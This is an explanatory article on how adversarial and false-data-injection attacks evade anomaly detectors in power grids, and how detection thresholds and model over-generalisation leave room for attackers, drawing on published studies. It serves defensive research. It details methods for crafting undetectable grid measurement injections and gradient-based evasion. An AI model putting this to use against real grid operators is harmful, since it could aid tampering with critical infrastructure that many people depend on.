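# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning anomaly detectors in power grids, and the role of model tolerance

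## How grid anomaly detectors work and what tolerance means

A power grid produces a steady stream of measurements from devices such as household meters and substation voltage sensors. Operators want to find abnormal readings, which may come from a failing sensor, a customer stealing electricity or an intruder tampering with data. An anomaly detector is a model that scores how far a reading departs from normal and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Many recent detectors are machine-learning models, often neural networks, that learn what is normal from past data.

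In an evasion attack, someone who can change the data a trained model receives can often alter it so that the model classifies an attack as normal. How far the attacker can go depends partly on the detector's tolerance, which is the amount of deviation it accepts without raising an alarm. Every detector needs some tolerance because meters are noisy and people use electricity at irregular times.

### Three kinds of data

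Smart meters record a household's electricity consumption, typically at intervals between a minute and an hour. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *On the Impact of Model Tolerance in Power Grid Anomaly Detection Systems*, used minute-by-minute readings from a single household for the years 2007 to 2009. Detectors use such data to look for electricity theft and demand-manipulation attacks. In electricity theft, the meter records less power than the customer uses. In a demand-manipulation attack, someone disturbs the grid by switching many compromised high-wattage devices, such as water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers, at the same time. The meter readings remain accurate in this second case because the attack changes the consumption itself.

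Further up the grid, a control centre collects measurements of power flows on lines, voltages, and the power entering or leaving each bus, a node where lines, generators and loads meet. It uses these measurements in a calculation called state estimation.

A detector can also read the network traffic that carries the measurements. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) separated the headers of network messages, which show which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message, from the payloads, which carry the reported values. They divided the traffic into windows, half a second long for one data set and two minutes for another, and described each window by features such as the number of packets and of distinct addresses. A falsified voltage in a payload may leave all of these features unchanged, in which case a detector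 that reads only headers will miss it, however much training data it has.

### State estimation and the bad-data test

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs, and its measurements contain errors. It therefore uses state estimation to infer the voltages and angles across the grid. (The angle is the timing of the alternating voltage at one bus relative to another, and differences in it largely determine how much power flows between them.) The calculation works because there are more measurements than unknowns. On a standard 14-bus test grid, Hoque and colleagues used 72 measurements to estimate 27 unknowns.

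Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*. The software starts from a trial state, computes what every meter should read in that state, and compares these values with the actual readings. It then adjusts the state until the weighted sum of squared differences is as small as possible, with more weight given to more precise meters. The remaining differences are called residuals.

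Take a toy case. Meters show 100 MW entering a substation and 60 MW and 40 MW leaving it, and the readings agree. If someone changes the 60 to 75, no state of the grid fits all three numbers and the residuals grow. The standard bad-data test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the meter's error variance:

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the i-th measurement, x̂ is the estimated state, hᵢ(x̂) is the reading that this state implies, and σᵢ is the typical size of the meter's error. If J exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. A companion test looks for the measurement with the largest residual relative to its expected spread. The software discards this suspect measurement and estimates the state again.

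With 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, ordinary noise gives a J of about 45. If the threshold is set at about 70, noise alone will exceed it only 1% of the time. This system uses no machine learning, but it still has a tolerance, which is the gap between 45 and 70.

The test checks whether the readings agree with one another. An attacker who has the grid model can falsify several readings consistently without changing the residuals, which is one reason researchers turned to learned detectors. The test also needs redundancy, and local distribution networks have much less of it than the long-distance transmission grid. Sayghe and colleagues describe distribution measurements that arrive at intervals of 15 minutes or longer, often unsynchronised, with forecasts and historical data filling the gaps.

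### Predict, reconstruct or classify

Learned detectors mostly follow one of three designs. A prediction detector forecasts the next reading from recent ones and treats a large error as suspicious. A reconstruction detector, usually a network called an autoencoder, compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If trained only on normal data, it should rebuild normal input well and abnormal input badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, and uses its estimated probability of an attack as the score.

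Classifiers are a natural choice where good examples of attacks exist, but such examples are scarce in power grids. According to the trade outlet EE Power, classifiers for electricity theft catch the kinds of attack present in their training data, while detectors trained on normal data can flag new kinds but perform well only with a well-chosen threshold.

The prediction design is the easiest to follow by hand. In Madabhushi and Dewri's system, a neural network takes the last 60 one-minute readings and predicts the current one. A formula then turns the miss into a score:

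score = |predicted − observed| / (average of |predicted − observed| so far)

A score of 1 means the miss is as large as the average miss. Suppose a house's average miss is 0.2 kW, the model predicts 1.5 kW and the meter shows 1.6 kW. The score is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.92 that Madabhushi and Dewri chose for one of their models, so the detector raises no alarm. If someone then switches on an extra 5 kW, the meter shows 6.6 kW, the score rises to 25.5 and the detector raises an alarm.

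Madabhushi and Dewri set the 0.92 threshold by running the model on three months of readings without attacks and taking the value that 80% of the scores stayed below. About a fifth of normal minutes therefore score higher, so the detector flags some 290 minutes a day in one household. At the 99.9th percentile, the threshold was 21.8, which flags one or two minutes a day. The 5 kW surge would still be flagged at that threshold, but a 4 kW surge, which scores 20.5, would be missed.

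The denominator of the score is an average over all earlier minutes, so it changes slowly. But a long attack that causes large misses raises it, and a fixed threshold then allows larger misses than before.

### The two rates

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked readings that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that it flags. With invented counts for 10,000 readings:

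| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked readings | 80 | 20 | 100 | Detection rate: 80/100 = 80% |
| Normal readings | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 | False alarm rate: 495/9,900 = 5% |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about one in seven, are for attacks, even though both rates look good. Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can give operators more false alarms than real ones.

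Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of these readings. Some papers report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, but neither measure shows whether the detector's mistakes are missed attacks or false alarms. Hoque and colleagues report F1 averages but treat recall for each attack type and the false alarm rate as the primary indicators. In several tests, they also set the thresholds to a common target of 5% false alarms, without which comparing recall means little.

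### Where tolerance comes from

An engineer sets the threshold, and this is the visible source of tolerance. Lower it and the detector flags smaller deviations, including normal ones.

The other source is the model. If the extra 5 kW load in the house stays on, high values fill the model's 60 input readings minute by minute. If the model then starts predicting high values, it may soon predict 6.5 kW when the meter shows 6.6 kW. The error is 0.1 kW and the score is 0.5, the same as in the ordinary minute before the attack began.

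A lower threshold cannot separate those two minutes, because flagging the attacked one would mean flagging the ordinary one as well. Tightening the threshold therefore does not remove the tolerance that comes from the model. Madabhushi and Dewri found this limit in their household data, where some sustained attacks went largely unflagged at the best compromise they could find for each model. Their later study, *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, uses the term over-generalisation for a model that follows abnormal input and predicts more of it, which shrinks the error that should raise the alarm.

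The most direct evidence comes from *Characterizing Prediction Model Responses to Attack Inputs*, in which Madabhushi and Dewri compared five neural networks. They summed the consumption of 114 apartments, trained each network on the total, and then added between 4 and 14 kW per apartment at 100 moments, in most cases for two hours. In three of the networks, the predictions followed the attacked readings so closely that the average gap between them stayed near zero even at the highest loads. These were a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, the plainest kind of neural network) and two recurrent networks with a built-in memory, the LSTM and the GRU. The other two, a temporal convolutional network and a hybrid called CNN-LSTM, pass filters along the series. Their predictions fell further behind the readings as the load grew, which produced the gap a detector needs to flag an attack.

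The networks' weights stayed fixed during the attack, so their response to it came from the function they had already learned. After a sudden jump in load, the predictions took as long to settle as the length of the input window, which was 60 minutes in the main test and 30 and 120 minutes in two others. A detector can catch a sudden attack while the predictions are unsettled. When the load ramped up in small steps, no such period appeared at the start. The experiment measured predictions, not alarms, so it does not by itself establish how many attacks a complete detector would miss.

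A model needs to track some changes in consumption. If a family comes home on a cold evening and turns on the heating, and the model doesn't adjust, its predictions will be far off until bedtime. But when an attack ends, a model that has tracked it goes on predicting high consumption for a while, and the detector flags normal minutes. Over-generalisation can therefore worsen both the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

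Hoque and colleagues describe the same effect in a trend filter that forecasts the next estimated state of the grid and is much simpler than a neural network. If a false bias grows slowly enough, the filter absorbs it into the trend and the forecast error returns to the level of noise. A similar effect occurs in reconstruction detectors when the network rebuilds unfamiliar input so well that little error is left to score.

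### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

Evasion attacks target a trained detector at run time, while poisoning attacks contaminate the data from which the detector learns. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review of attacks on grid models. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids* describes a poisoning attack on smart-meter detectors that perturbs existing readings, because a metering series has fixed time slots and no room for extra points. Poisoning can also affect tolerance when the threshold is set at a percentile of past scores, because a few abnormal readings among the supposedly normal data raise the threshold.

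A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained weights, while a grey-box attacker knows only its structure. Madabhushi and Dewri use "black-box" in two senses. In their threshold study, a black-box attacker can submit inputs to the model and observe the outputs. In their over-generalisation study, the attacker knows nothing about the model and only switches on devices. Results against one kind of black-box attacker may not hold against the other.

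An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute model and design an attack on it that may also work on the real one. Such transfer attacks are usually weaker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) hardened a network that reads handwritten digits. It kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried and more than 95% against black-box and transfer attacks. *SearchFromFree* (2020) tested attacks on neural networks that classify electricity meter data as normal or theft. White-box attacks reduced the detection accuracy of all three network types to zero, but the black-box version needed a larger search to do well against one of them, a convolutional network.

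An adaptive attacker adjusts to the detector and defence in use. Hoque and colleagues model this by letting the attacker query the deployed detector instead of a substitute. Good results deserve some suspicion if a defence was tested only against attacks designed before it existed, because those attacks were not adapted to it.

An attacker could have a perfect copy of the detector and still not know the grid well enough to choose false readings that agree with one another. Sayghe and colleagues classify attackers on state estimation by whether they have the full network layout and line data or only part of it. Those with only part must first approximate the rest from measurements or market data.

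### The gradient-sign methods

Much of the white-box research uses two closely related methods. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

- x is the original input, for instance 60 meter readings, and x′ is the altered input.
- θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct output.
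- L is the loss, a number for how wrong the model's output is.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, which gives for each reading how fast the loss rises as that reading rises.
- sign keeps only the direction, plus or minus.
- ε is the size of the change, the same for every reading.

Every reading moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. The method works because small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. With 60 readings, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1 kW, the output moves by 0.3 kW, although no single reading moves by more than 0.1 kW. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the effect can be much larger. The error rate of a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Grid detectors often have fewer inputs (60 in the household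 system, 34 in the detector that Hoque and colleagues built from combined traffic and grid measurements), so we can't assume the attack would do them as much damage.

The plus sign in the formula makes the model wrong in any direction, and an evader usually wants a particular result. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the second form:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

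Here t is the output that the attacker wants, such as "normal", and the minus sign moves the input towards it. This differs from an attack that only increases the model's error. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) used FGSM against three networks that forecast household consumption and raised their error by 11% to 19.9%. Such perturbations would tend to set off alarms in a prediction-based detector, because a larger error means a higher score. To evade the detector, the attacker has to move the prediction towards the attacked reading.

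FGSM takes one large step and so relies on the gradient staying roughly constant along the way, which in a neural network it often does not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)))

In this formula, xᵏ is the input after k steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which pulls any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points near each input and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better. The basic iterative method is nearly the same as PGD but clips the change instead of projecting it, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that it gives better results than a single step. *Federated Learning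 for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) tested detectors that many participants train together without pooling their data. There too, PGD did more harm than single-step FGSM, cutting accuracy by over 10%.

Both methods let every input move independently within ±ε, which real grids seldom allow. Measurements from connected lines must satisfy the power-flow equations, and an attacker who controls water heaters can change consumption only by the amount the heaters draw. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on a grid model must also get past the operators and the older detectors already in place. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their gradient attacks on detector inputs as stress tests and do not claim that anyone could carry them out on a grid.

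## Theory: how much room a detection threshold leaves an attacker

A bad-data test sets a threshold for how far grid measurements may disagree with one another. A linear model of the grid lets us calculate exactly how much false data an attacker can add without exceeding that threshold. This amount depends more on which meters the attacker controls and how well they know the grid than on where the operator sets the threshold.

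### The linear model and its threshold

The power flowing along a line depends on the sine of the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. For small differences the sine is close to the angle itself, so engineers often use a linear approximation. They call it the DC model, although the grid still carries alternating current. It holds every voltage at its normal level and ignores reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without delivering energy. The measurements then follow

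z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m measurements.
- x is the list of n unknown voltage angles.
- H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that gives the effect of each angle on each measurement. It depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines.
- e is the list of meter errors.

The least-squares estimate of the angles is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W weights each meter by 1/σ². If two equally precise meters read the same quantity, the formula simply gives their average. The residual test raises an alarm when

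‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, and τ is the threshold. If we first divide each residual by its meter's typical error, the square of this norm is J from the previous section.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes how an operator can choose τ. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J has a known distribution that depends only on m − n, the number of surplus measurements. The operator chooses a small probability and sets τ so that noise alone pushes J above it with that probability. This fixes the false alarm rate but doesn't account for how much damage an attack below the threshold could do.

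### Why a consistent injection leaves the residual unchanged

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the measurements. Liu and colleagues, who first published the result at a conference in 2009, proved that the attack passes the test whenever a = Hc for some list of angle shifts c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

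The attack shifts the estimate by exactly c but leaves every residual unchanged, so the measurements also pass the companion test on the largest residual. The attacker can make c as large as they like, and lowering τ doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to flag the attacked measurements would also have flagged the unaltered ones.

The substation from the previous section, with 100 MW entering and 60 MW and 40 MW leaving, works the same way. If an attacker changes the 60 to 75, the readings no longer balance, but changing the 100 to 115 as well restores the balance. The three readings are then consistent with a substation that carries 115 MW, so comparing them with each other can't reveal the change.

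In the linear model, the attacker needs to know H but not the current measurements or the current state of the grid. Getting access to the meters is harder. If the attacker can't reach a meter, its entry in a must be zero, which limits the possible shifts. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters always has at least one undetectable attack. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker would need more than 800 meters for that guarantee, but much smaller sets often suffice. In trials with randomly chosen meters, controlling 30% of them made an undetectable attack possible about 60% of the time, and controlling more than 40% made one possible almost every time.

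An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs only four, because each angle affects only the measurements at its own bus and nearby. For a bus connected to the grid by a single line, there are four such measurements: the power entering the bus, the power entering its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. This attack falsifies one angle at the edge of the grid. To put a chosen error into a particular angle, the attacker needed up to 27 meters.

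These counts come from simulations that assume the attacker knows the correct H. Liu and colleagues stress that maintenance and equipment failures often change the layout of a real grid, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are also in protected substations. They conclude that such attacks did not pose an immediate threat to power grids, and that experienced operators might notice anomalies that the test had missed.

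### Imperfect injections

An attacker with an outdated grid model, or without one of the necessary meters, cannot produce a = Hc exactly. Let c now be whatever shift the attack causes in the estimate, and let t = a − Hc be the part of the attack that no shift can explain. If r is the residual before the attack, the residual afterwards is r + t. Its norm is at most ‖r‖ + ‖t‖, so the attack is certain to pass if

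‖t‖ ≤ τ − ‖r‖

The inconsistent part has to fit into the gap between the normal residual and the threshold. Tolerance matters because raising τ widens this gap.

If two equally precise meters measure the same quantity and show 1.00 and 1.02, the estimate is 1.01, the residuals are −0.01 and +0.01, and their norm is the difference between the readings divided by √2, or 0.014. With a threshold of 0.05, the readings may differ by up to 0.05 × √2 = 0.071. An attacker who controls the lower meter can therefore raise its reading by 0.091, from 1.00 to 1.091, which moves the estimate by 0.045. With a threshold of 0.10, the attacker can raise the reading by 0.161 and move the estimate by 0.081.

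At the lower threshold, the inequality above guarantees only that an addition of 0.051 will pass. The attacker can add more than that here because the false reading first closes the existing gap of 0.02 and then opens a new one in the opposite direction. Raising the higher meter instead would widen the gap from the start, and the limit would be 0.051.

An attacker who controls both meters can raise them by the same amount and move the estimate anywhere, at either threshold. But suppose the operator adds a third, equally precise meter that the attacker cannot reach, and it reads 1.01. The attacker still controls two meters, yet the threshold now limits the attack again:

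| Meters the attacker controls | Largest shift of the estimate, threshold 0.05 | Largest shift, threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Both of two | no limit | no limit |
| Two of three | 0.041 | 0.082 |

Tolerance thus limits only an attacker who cannot alter all the necessary meters, or who lacks the knowledge to make the false readings fully consistent. In this example, one trustworthy meter would limit the attacker more than any change of threshold.

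In a larger grid, the attacker usually cannot predict the noise in every meter, and so cannot design an attack that the noise will cancel. On the 14-bus grid from the previous section, noise alone gives a J of about 45, and the threshold is about 70. With t measured in units of typical meter error, an attack raises J by ‖t‖² on average. When ‖t‖ is 5, the average J reaches the threshold and the test flags about half of the attacked snapshots. When ‖t‖ is 3, it flags about one in twelve, compared with one in a hundred normal snapshots.

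Lowering the threshold changes these figures only a little. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of snapshots instead of 1%, the threshold falls to about 62, and the average attack reaches it at a size of about 4 instead of 5, a reduction of less than a fifth. The companion test helps more if the inconsistency comes from a single false meter. An inconsistency of size 5 would then give that meter a normalised residual of about 5, well above the limit of 3 that Hoque and colleagues use.

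The same amount of room under the threshold can allow very different errors, depending on the grid and the meters under attack. Liu and colleagues calculate the largest error an attacker can cause by multiplying the room, τ − ‖r‖, by a factor that reflects both. The result can be too low because it relies on the cautious inequality. For the two meters, it gives 0.025 instead of 0.045. They then simulated attackers who controlled at most a tenth of the meters and could not mount a consistent attack. With equal room under the threshold, the average largest error was below 1 on a 9-bus grid and above 10 on the 300-bus grid. Within the larger grid, about 90% of the angles could be off by no more than 2, while a few could be off by as much as 8.5, so a single threshold for the whole grid protects some parts much better than others. The threshold and meter weights in these simulations were illustrative,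 so the differences are more informative than the absolute values.

An attacker with partial knowledge can also be easier to detect than one with none. In a simulation with the linear model, Hoque and colleagues varied how consistent the attacker could make a false injection, from a crude change on one line to a fully consistent injection, a = Hc. The attackers in between were the easiest to detect because they falsified many readings by large amounts and the readings did not agree. The detection rate fell to the false alarm rate only when the attacker had complete knowledge.

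### Linear attacks and the nonlinear estimator

Operators' estimators use the full power-flow equations, z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function of the voltages and angles. An injection that is consistent with the linear model is only approximately consistent with this one.

On a line that carries 1,000 MW times the sine of the angle difference between its ends, with both voltages at their normal level, a difference of 10 degrees gives a flow of 174 MW. To make the control centre believe the difference is 14 degrees, an attacker using the linear model would add 69.8 MW to the flow reading. The true flow at 14 degrees is only 68.3 MW higher, so the reading is off by 1.5 MW, which may well be hidden by the meter's noise. For a false shift of 20 degrees instead of 4, the mismatch is almost 23 MW.

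Reactive power readings expose the attack sooner. The linear model omits reactive power, so an attack based only on that model leaves those readings unchanged. On this line, a real change from 10 to 14 degrees would raise the reactive flow from 15 to 30 Mvar (the unit for reactive power). If the meter still shows 15, the estimator has to fit both an active flow that matches 14 degrees and a reactive flow that matches 10.

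The mismatch corresponds to t in the previous derivation, and the attack passes if the mismatch is small enough. Hoque and colleagues tested linear attacks against a nonlinear estimator on the 14-bus grid. The test flagged the attacks when the attacker knew little of the grid's layout, but J fell below the threshold as that knowledge approached 50% to 100%. The nonlinearity therefore makes linear attacks, especially large ones, riskier for the attacker but doesn't reliably stop them.

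Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, give the exact nonlinear form:

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

The attack works because it changes the measurements from h(x̂) + r to h(x̂ + c) + r, leaving r unchanged. The state x̂ + c therefore fits the false measurements exactly as well as x̂ fitted the honest ones. The estimator looks for the best fit, so its final J cannot be higher than before the attack.

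The exact form requires more of the attacker. In the linear model, the same a works at any hour because it depends only on H. The exact form also depends on the state of the grid, so the attacker has to know the present voltages and angles around the target and recompute the injection as demand changes. The attacker must also control the meters that measure the voltages and reactive power the shift would affect, in order to falsify their readings. Any error in what the attacker knows produces a mismatch that again has to fit under the threshold.

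An attack built with perfect knowledge does not change the residuals, so the residual test cannot detect it. In their 14-bus simulation, Hoque and colleagues used the exact form of the attack to shift the estimate of one angle 4 degrees from its true value. The average J was 43.6 with and without the attack, the largest normalised residual was 2.47 in both cases, and the tests flagged no attacked snapshot. On a 118-bus grid, J stayed at 417, below the threshold of 539, while the estimate was 4.02 degrees from the true value.

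### The learned detector as a second condition

With 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, the residual test checks 45 independent ways in which the measurements could disagree. The measurements can also change in 27 independent ways that the test cannot detect, because these look like changes in the state of the grid. A learned detector can catch some of them by flagging a state that satisfies the equations but is unusual, such as heavy demand at a bus where demand is normally low at that hour.

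The attacker then has two conditions to meet at once:

1. The measurements must be consistent enough to keep the residual below τ.
2. The learned detector must classify them as normal.

Chen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker and start from a consistent injection that the learned detector flags. They look for the smallest further change that makes the detector classify the measurements as normal. The change has to be small because a large one could undo the false shift the attack was meant to produce. It also has to be consistent with the power-flow equations and use only meters the attacker already controls.

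The two conditions together are much stricter than either alone. Most changes a plain gradient-sign attack could make to grid measurements would raise the residual. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who keeps the measurements consistent can change them in at most 27 independent directions instead of 72, and in fewer if some meters are out of reach. Even so, Chen and colleagues and Hoque and colleagues each constructed attacks in simulation that met both conditions.

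The threshold of a learned detector can limit a fully consistent attacker, which τ cannot do. The size of that limit depends on the training data and the model, and there is no formula for calculating it in advance, as there is for the residual test. A single snapshot contains nothing abnormal if the grid is often in the false state, for instance when an ordinary evening load is reported on a quiet afternoon. To detect such an attack, any detector would also need the time of day, the preceding measurements or some reading outside the attacker's control.

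### Choosing a threshold by the damage it lets through

If an attacker knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold, the detection rate is zero at every setting. Detectors then can't be compared in the usual way, by their detection rate at a given false alarm rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed a different measure for this case in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). For each threshold, they plot the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. A better detector allows less deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

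They prefer the time between false alarms to the false alarm rate because the rate means little unless you know how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks once a second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while one that checks every 15 minutes raises one about every ten days.

The two-meter example shows how to use the measure, with a single shift in place of a deviation per unit of time. Assume that the attacker controls the lower meter, that each meter has a typical error of 0.02 and that the test runs once a minute:

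| Threshold | Largest undetected shift | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 80 minutes |
| 0.07 | 0.059 | 36 hours |
| 0.10 | 0.081 | 3 years |

An operator who can tolerate an error of 0.06 would set τ to 0.07 and expect a false alarm every day and a half. If the largest safe error were 0.045, the operator would have to accept a false alarm every 80 minutes. If that were too often, no threshold would meet both requirements, and the operator would need better meters or a different detector. An operator who chose τ from the false alarm rate alone would not notice this conflict.

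Urbina and colleagues used their measure to compare two kinds of test. A stateless test looks at each prediction error separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds τ. A stateful test keeps a running total:

S ← max(0, S + |error| − δ)

Here δ is a small allowance for normal noise, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds τ. Against a stateless test, an attacker can report a value that differs from the prediction by τ at every step. If the model bases each prediction on the last reported value, these differences add up. Against the stateful test, the attacker can use up τ only once and is then limited to δ per step. With τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.002, sixty steps allow a total deviation of 3.0 under the stateless test and 0.17 under the stateful test.

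Equal thresholds don't produce equal numbers of false alarms, so this comparison is not quite fair. The plot instead compares the tests at matched intervals between false alarms. The stateful test still left the attacker less room in a water-treatment testbed, in traffic recorded at a working water utility and in a simulation of grid frequency control. The exception was at extremely low thresholds in the frequency simulation, where false alarms came every few seconds.

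The testbed experiment shows how a physical limit can determine the threshold. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, and the tank would overflow if the two differed by more than 0.3 metres. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A threshold that gave one false alarm in about 170 minutes was enough with the stateful test. That interval is a rough estimate because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

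In the frequency simulation, the attacker manipulated equipment that helps hold the grid at 60 Hz. The damage depended on the controller as well as the detector. A controller that reacted only to the present error allowed a lasting deviation. One that also reacted to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, although the frequency could still swing widely on the way. When the attacker falsified sensor readings instead, both controllers allowed the same lasting deviation. In a real grid, protective equipment would disconnect parts of the grid long before the frequency moved as far as it did in the simulation.

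It is hard to measure both of the plot's axes, false alarms and largest deviation, on the same system. Urbina and colleagues consider data from working systems the best source for false alarms, but nobody can run harmful attacks on those systems to find the largest deviation. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are only as realistic as their noise. A grid operator would probably have to take false alarms from operating data and the largest deviation from simulation.

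The measure also assumes that a lower threshold limits the attacker to smaller deviations. Urbina and colleagues point out that this fails if the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, because the reported values can then match the model's predictions while the equipment does something else. An attack with a = Hc similarly leaves the residual unchanged. In both cases, the largest undetected deviation is the same at every threshold, so accepting more false alarms does not reduce it.

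## Household experiments: choosing a threshold for demand attacks

No formula shows how far an attacker can go before a learned detector flags the attack, so researchers have to simulate attacks and count how many are flagged. Madabhushi and Dewri did this in 2022 for demand-manipulation attacks. The meter readings are accurate in these attacks, so the detector can only compare each reading with the household's usual demand.

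Madabhushi and Dewri tried three networks and found no threshold for any of them that would catch most attacks without flagging many ordinary minutes. Part of the difficulty comes from the networks, and part probably from the formula that turns a prediction error into an anomaly score.

### One home, three networks, 2,000 attacks

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* data set contains about two million readings from a house in Sceaux, near Paris, taken every minute from December 2006 to November 2010. About 1.25% of the rows have missing values. Madabhushi and Dewri used the years 2007 to 2009 and filled each gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. They trained the networks on the first 21 months, used the last three months of 2008 for validation and for setting thresholds, and kept 2009 for the attacks.

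The three networks were an MLP with one layer of 100 units, an LSTM with three recurrent layers, and a CNN-LSTM with two layers of short filters followed by an LSTM layer.

Madabhushi and Dewri tried several sizes of each network and kept the version with the smallest error on the validation months. The MLP had the lowest root mean squared error (0.099), followed by the LSTM (0.114) and the CNN-LSTM (0.145), but the CNN-LSTM was the best detector. Accuracy on normal data was therefore a poor guide to detection performance here, though three networks are too few to establish a rule.

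To simulate an attack, Madabhushi and Dewri picked a share of the minutes of 2009 at random and added the same amount of power to each. The share ran from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the addition from 1 to 100 kW in steps of 1 kW, which gives 20 × 100 = 2,000 attack profiles. The profile with 20% and 5 kW, for example, raises 105,120 of the year's 525,600 readings by 5 kW. Such an attack requires no knowledge of the detector. For the comparison, they sorted the profiles into nine types, from small and rare additions to large and frequent ones.

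### The threshold dilemma

Madabhushi and Dewri took ten candidate thresholds from the anomaly scores of the validation months, ranging from the 60th percentile to the 99.999th. They show the results for four of the ten, which for the MLP were as follows:

| Percentile | Threshold | False alarms during attacks | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 0.39 | Moderate to high for every type of attack | Best of the four |
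| 70th | 0.54 | More than at the 80th | Better than at the 80th |
| 80th | 0.92 | Fewer than at the 60th | Moderate to low once more than half the minutes are under attack |
| 90th | 2.14 | Few, unless the attack affects 80% of minutes or more | Poor from 25% of minutes upwards, and almost none for six of the nine types |

Madabhushi and Dewri illustrate what they call the threshold dilemma by working through the choice as an operator might. The operator starts with a threshold of 2.14 because frequent false alarms are a nuisance, but finds that the detector misses most types of attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.39 catches many of them but brings false alarms everywhere. At 0.92 the detector misses the frequent attacks again, and at 0.54 the false alarms return. With the LSTM and the CNN-LSTM too, each higher threshold produced fewer false alarms and fewer detections.

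The researchers settled on the 80th percentile for the MLP and the CNN-LSTM (0.92 for both) and the 70th for the LSTM (0.74). They judged the balance between the two rates without setting a limit on false alarms or a cost for a missed attack. They also based the choice on the same 2009 attacks they then used to discuss what the detectors miss. An operator would not have those attacks in advance and would probably choose less well.

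### Alarms per household per day

The percentile also determines how many false alarms to expect when there is no attack. At the 80th, the detector flags 20% of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or 288. The same calculation for other percentiles gives:

| Percentile | MLP threshold | Flagged minutes per day, one home | Flagged minutes per day, 3,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 0.39 | 576 | 1,728,000 |
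| 70th | 0.54 | 432 | 1,296,000 |
| 80th | 0.92 | 288 | 864,000 |
| 90th | 2.14 | 144 | 432,000 |
| 99th | 11.94 | 14.4 | 43,200 |
| 99.9th | 21.8 | 1.4 | 4,320 |
| 99.999th | 39.4 | 0.014 | 43 |

These figures assume that every home behaves as the French one did in the validation months. The last row is also a weak estimate because those months contain only 132,480 minutes, so the 99.999th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores. The table may also overstate the number of separate incidents, since several flagged minutes may belong to one event.

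Every detector trades missed attacks against false alarms, but the MLP detector does badly on both. Even at the 90th percentile, the highest of the four thresholds compared, it flags 144 ordinary minutes a day in each home, which is more than any utility could follow up, and it already misses most types of attack.

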